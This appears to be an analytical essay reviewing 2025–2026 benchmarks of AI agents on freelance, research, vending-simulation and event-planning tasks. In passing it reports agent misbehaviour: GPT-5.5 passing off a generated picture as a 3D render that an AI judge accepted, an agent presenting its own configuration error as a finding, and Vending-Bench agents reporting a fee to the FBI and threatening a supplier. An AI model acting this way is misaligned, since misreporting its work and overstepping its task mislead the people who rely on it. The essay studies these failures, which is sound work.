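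The main score is the automation rate, the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives much higher figures for models tested about eight months later.

| Agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus, best at launch | 2.5% | 6 |
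| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives Fable 5's figure as 16.1%. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the official leaderboard, gives it as 15.8% and lists no newer model.

The testers changed the harness and the budget between the first and last of these results. At launch, each agent could spend up to $30 per project. The three newest models had a budget of $50 ($150 for Fable 5) and up to 24 hours on a computer with more than 30 professional applications. A second agent also reviewed each draft as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. Nobody has published results for the launch models in this setup, so it is unclear how much of the sixfold rise came from training and how much from the new harness and budget.

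Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 allow a better comparison because both ran in Claude Code with the same kind of critic. Fable 5 had a larger budget, but this mainly offset its higher price per token. Fable 5 completed 18 more projects than Opus 4.8, a difference unlikely to be chance, so the newer model was better at work that only people could grade. This doesn't prove that skills carried over from code and mathematics, because Anthropic may have trained Fable 5 directly on design and office work, with people or other models as graders.

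Many of the failures at launch were basic defects that had little to do with taste. Of the agents' submissions, 35.7% were incomplete and 17.6% contained corrupt, empty or unusable files. One agent delivered eight seconds of video when the client wanted eight minutes, an error that a very short program could detect. The few successes included logos, advertisements and sound effects, whose quality is partly a matter of taste. One would expect the opposite pattern if checkability alone determined what agents can do. The successes were also partly due to the harness, in which Scale Labs gave the agents separate tools for generating images, speech and video.

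The Center for AI Safety also used the freelance projects to test an AI judge it had built. The judge opens both versions of a project and decides whether a client would accept the agent's. The testers set its threshold so that its overall pass rate on earlier models matched that of human evaluators, then tried it on two new models.

| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
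| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

People had rejected at least 65% of the GPT-5.5 work that the judge passed, even assuming the judge passed everything they accepted. Reinforcement learning with this judge would mostly reward bad work. One client wanted a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom, with realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 built a crude, untextured model and made an attractive picture with an image generator. A judge has to open and inspect the 3D file to catch this, and today's agents are weak at operating 3D software. The judge ranked the AI models almost correctly, so it may be good enough to choose between two attempts even though its absolute scores are wrong.

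A perfect score on the index would not mean that agents could replace freelancers. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained. A professional had already turned the client's wishes into a brief, and the index's designers left out jobs that involve talking to the client or working in a team.

### Work at a research organisation

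Epoch AI has tested newer models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the standards Epoch would apply to an employee. A manager would have rejected or revised all of these results.

The models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that called for judgement. When Fable 5.1 designed a graphic from many examples of Epoch's style, it put so much into the chart that the message was lost. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on answer length too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A program could have detected the missing answers, but the agent needed judgement to recognise that its own mistake had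 caused them.

The 65% figure also leaves out one success. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If testers keep dropping the tasks that agents master, the average can stay low while the amount of automated work grows.

In November 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's capabilities index, and found that none met the standard for an employee. Informal reports are more enthusiastic. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, asked Fable 5.2 to start a profitable business and do original research, and called it "almost" AGI. Mollick's impressions are weaker evidence than a test with a fixed standard.

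### A simulated vending machine

Agents can also fail at long projects with a measurable goal. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine that costs $2 a day. It emails suppliers, orders stock, sets prices and collects the money. Its score is its final net worth, counting cash and unsold goods. Each model made five attempts of up to 2,000 messages, and one person tried the task once, for five hours.

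| Player | Average net worth | Worst attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| One person | $844 | Only one attempt |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

Sonnet's average beat the person's score, but it sold nothing in its worst attempt. The breakdowns usually began with a small misunderstanding. For example, a supplier's email gave a delivery date, and the agent tried to restock the machine that morning, before the goods had arrived. In one run, Sonnet decided that the business had failed, declared it closed, and reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money and gave it one second to pay. In another run, o3-mini started describing its actions instead of calling its tools, and continued for about 1,300 messages.

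Backlund and Petersson checked whether the models failed because their memory filled up. Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory was full, and GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory than a smaller one. Memory limits alone don't explain the breakdowns, and neither does the lack of a clear goal. These agents failed because they couldn't recover from an early mistake, which is also how errors accumulate in shorter tasks.

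The test has since become harder. *AutoVend* (2026) describes a second version that lasts a simulated year, an arena in which several agents compete, and similar tests set in a supermarket and in online shops. In a real version, Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Second Thoughts' *GPT-5* (2025) cites that shop in arguing that agents weren't ready for the real world. All the breakdowns above involved models from 2024 and early 2025, so they are poor evidence about the agents of late 2026.

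### Two unpublished research questions

Forecasts of very rapid AI progress often assume that agents will take over AI research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. The agents couldn't look up the findings, and the researchers who wrote the papers knew the subject well enough to grade the results. One question concerned the personas, or characters, that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when new data differ from the data that a model for tables normally handles.

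Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had to write a paper good enough for a top conference. It had six days, $3,000 of model use, graphics processors for experiments and full web access. The researchers gave one paper 2 out of 6, a "reject", and the other 1, a "strong reject".

The agents had no trouble with the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Nearly all the study's collaborators who answered a survey beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The original authors found that the agents' first ideas resembled their own.

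The agents had trouble deciding what to do with those ideas. They tried them on small or artificial datasets and gave up on the most ambitious ideas within ten hours. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents used less than half of their budget for model calls, although they could see how much remained and had been told to use it.

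The agents also received plenty of criticism. A second agent reviewed each draft, never recommended acceptance, and raised many of the objections that the human reviewers raised later. The first agent responded by narrowing its claims and adding caveats. It treated a fatal flaw in the data much like a minor complaint and never started again with a different approach.

The reviewing agent identified serious weaknesses, which bears directly on Ruthenis's claim that models can't recognise good ideas. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable reviewer of this kind could supply the reward that open-ended research lacks. But both papers were bad, so the agent may simply reject everything. Someone would have to give it good papers as well to find out.

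Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers were co-authors of the study who knew that an AI system had written the papers. Conference reviewing is also unreliable, since two NeurIPS committees that judged the same papers disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. But these papers weren't borderline, and an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness failed in much the same ways on one of the questions. A more serious gap is that no human researcher tried the questions under the same six-day limit, while the original authors had months.

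OpenAI's agents also still rely on people in the company's own research. In September, OpenAI reported that more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that take a person four to eight hours had needed human intervention. If that was still true in October, when agents succeeded on about 35% of such tasks, they completed fewer than 18% of the tasks without intervention.

Naam reads OpenAI's chart as showing an 80% horizon of only about 15 minutes on real research tasks. The published success rates roughly support this. A curve of the type METR uses, drawn through 46% success at 2.8 hours and 35% at 5.7 hours (the midpoints of the two time ranges on a logarithmic scale), reaches 80% at about 16 minutes. This is only a rough check, because it extrapolates a long way from two points.

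### Research with a measurable target

By contrast, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that its automated alignment researchers, agents that try to correct unwanted behaviour in AI models, mitigated all ten failures chosen as targets. Kirgis and colleagues cite other successes with fixed measures, in which agents beat human experts at improving the training of small language models and at using weaker models to train stronger ones.

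A measurable target probably explains much of the difference. Once someone has chosen a failure and a way to measure it, an agent can try a correction, measure again and keep whatever works. It doesn't have to decide which question is worth asking or when the evidence is good enough, which are the decisions the agents in the NeurIPS study got wrong. A correction may still improve the measurement without removing the cause of the failure.

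An agent can go wrong even when it has something to measure, as the work on a detector for unusual data shows. Part of that question had a numerical answer, since one can count how often a detector raises the alarm correctly, but the agent still had to choose the datasets and the methods to compare. It tried a handful of signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no useful signal existed. Its author-reviewer called this a "huge leap". A fairer test of how much a fixed measure matters would give the same agent the same question with and without one, because in the existing comparison the agents, the budgets and the people judging the results also differ.

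### Parties and weddings

In January 2026 Cotra gave an 80% chance that by the end of the year an AI could organise a birthday party for about 20 children and adults, including invitations, replies, food and decorations, while keeping to a budget and dietary restrictions. She gave a 20% chance that by then it could organise a typical wedding with 100 guests, which involves finding a venue, negotiating with caterers and photographers, and keeping a seating plan.

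On 13 August, Cotra scored both predictions in Planned Obsolescence. She judged the party unclear because every component seemed to be within reach, but she knew of no documented case. She asked two models whether an agent had already done it. Fable's answer was that one probably had, without anyone reporting it, and Sol's was that one probably hadn't. Cotra leaned towards Sol's answer. She added that an agent might manage a party if someone took more trouble over the harness and spent more on computation than a child's party is worth.

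AI had clearly not planned an entire wedding. People would pay for such a service, and Cotra was sure she would have heard of the first such wedding. She expected weak reliability and judgement to cause serious trouble in a project of that size. Both forecasts run until the end of December.

### Why agents still fall short

Agents may fall short on open-ended work because training had no good reward for it, because they judge poorly, because they make too many errors, or because nobody has paid for a proper attempt. The lack of a good reward could cause poor judgement, but the two explanations still lead to different expectations.

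| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Missing reward | Progress is fastest where checking is easy, and a good grader would lead to rapid gains |
| Weak judgement | Agents carry out the parts well but choose badly, even with time, money and criticism available |
| Low reliability | Results vary between attempts, and longer projects fail more often |
| Nobody paid | A larger budget and a better harness turn failures into successes |

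Cotra's other scores fit the first explanation. By August, mathematics was well ahead of her forecasts, while events and video were roughly on track. Several people also told her that agents could find a proof but couldn't explain it well enough to write the paper, which fits because a program can check the proof but not the explanation. The first explanation accounts less easily for the improvement on freelance projects, unless developers have found usable rewards for that kind of work.

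Weak judgement best explains the failed research papers. The agents chose badly even though they had working code, a list of the main faults and money left, so a lack of funding can't explain the failures. Random errors can't explain them either, because similar failures appeared in all five of the study's runs, including two pilots.

Low reliability fits the vending machine results, where the same model could triple its money or sell nothing, but it doesn't fit the freelance results well. If a steady rate of errors were the main problem, agents should have done worse on longer freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates didn't fall with project length and may even have risen slightly. Agents failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing a piece of music, and finished some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. What an agent can see, hear and operate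 seems to matter more in this kind of work than how long it has to keep going.

The birthday party may be missing because nobody paid for an attempt, and higher spending may have contributed to the gains on freelance projects. But low spending explains failures less well as budgets grow. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project, close to the median of $200 that professionals charged, and it still failed on 84% of them.

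Ruthenis's central claim held in part. Contrary to the strict version of his claim, agents have improved at work that only people can grade, but they remain much weaker at it than at code and mathematics. The claim that agents can't yet be left to do most open-ended professional work still stands, because Epoch's November test included some of the strongest models available and none met the standard. No one can yet test whether better judgement will come with the next models or needs a new kind of reward. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their study with more papers, newer models and better harnesses.
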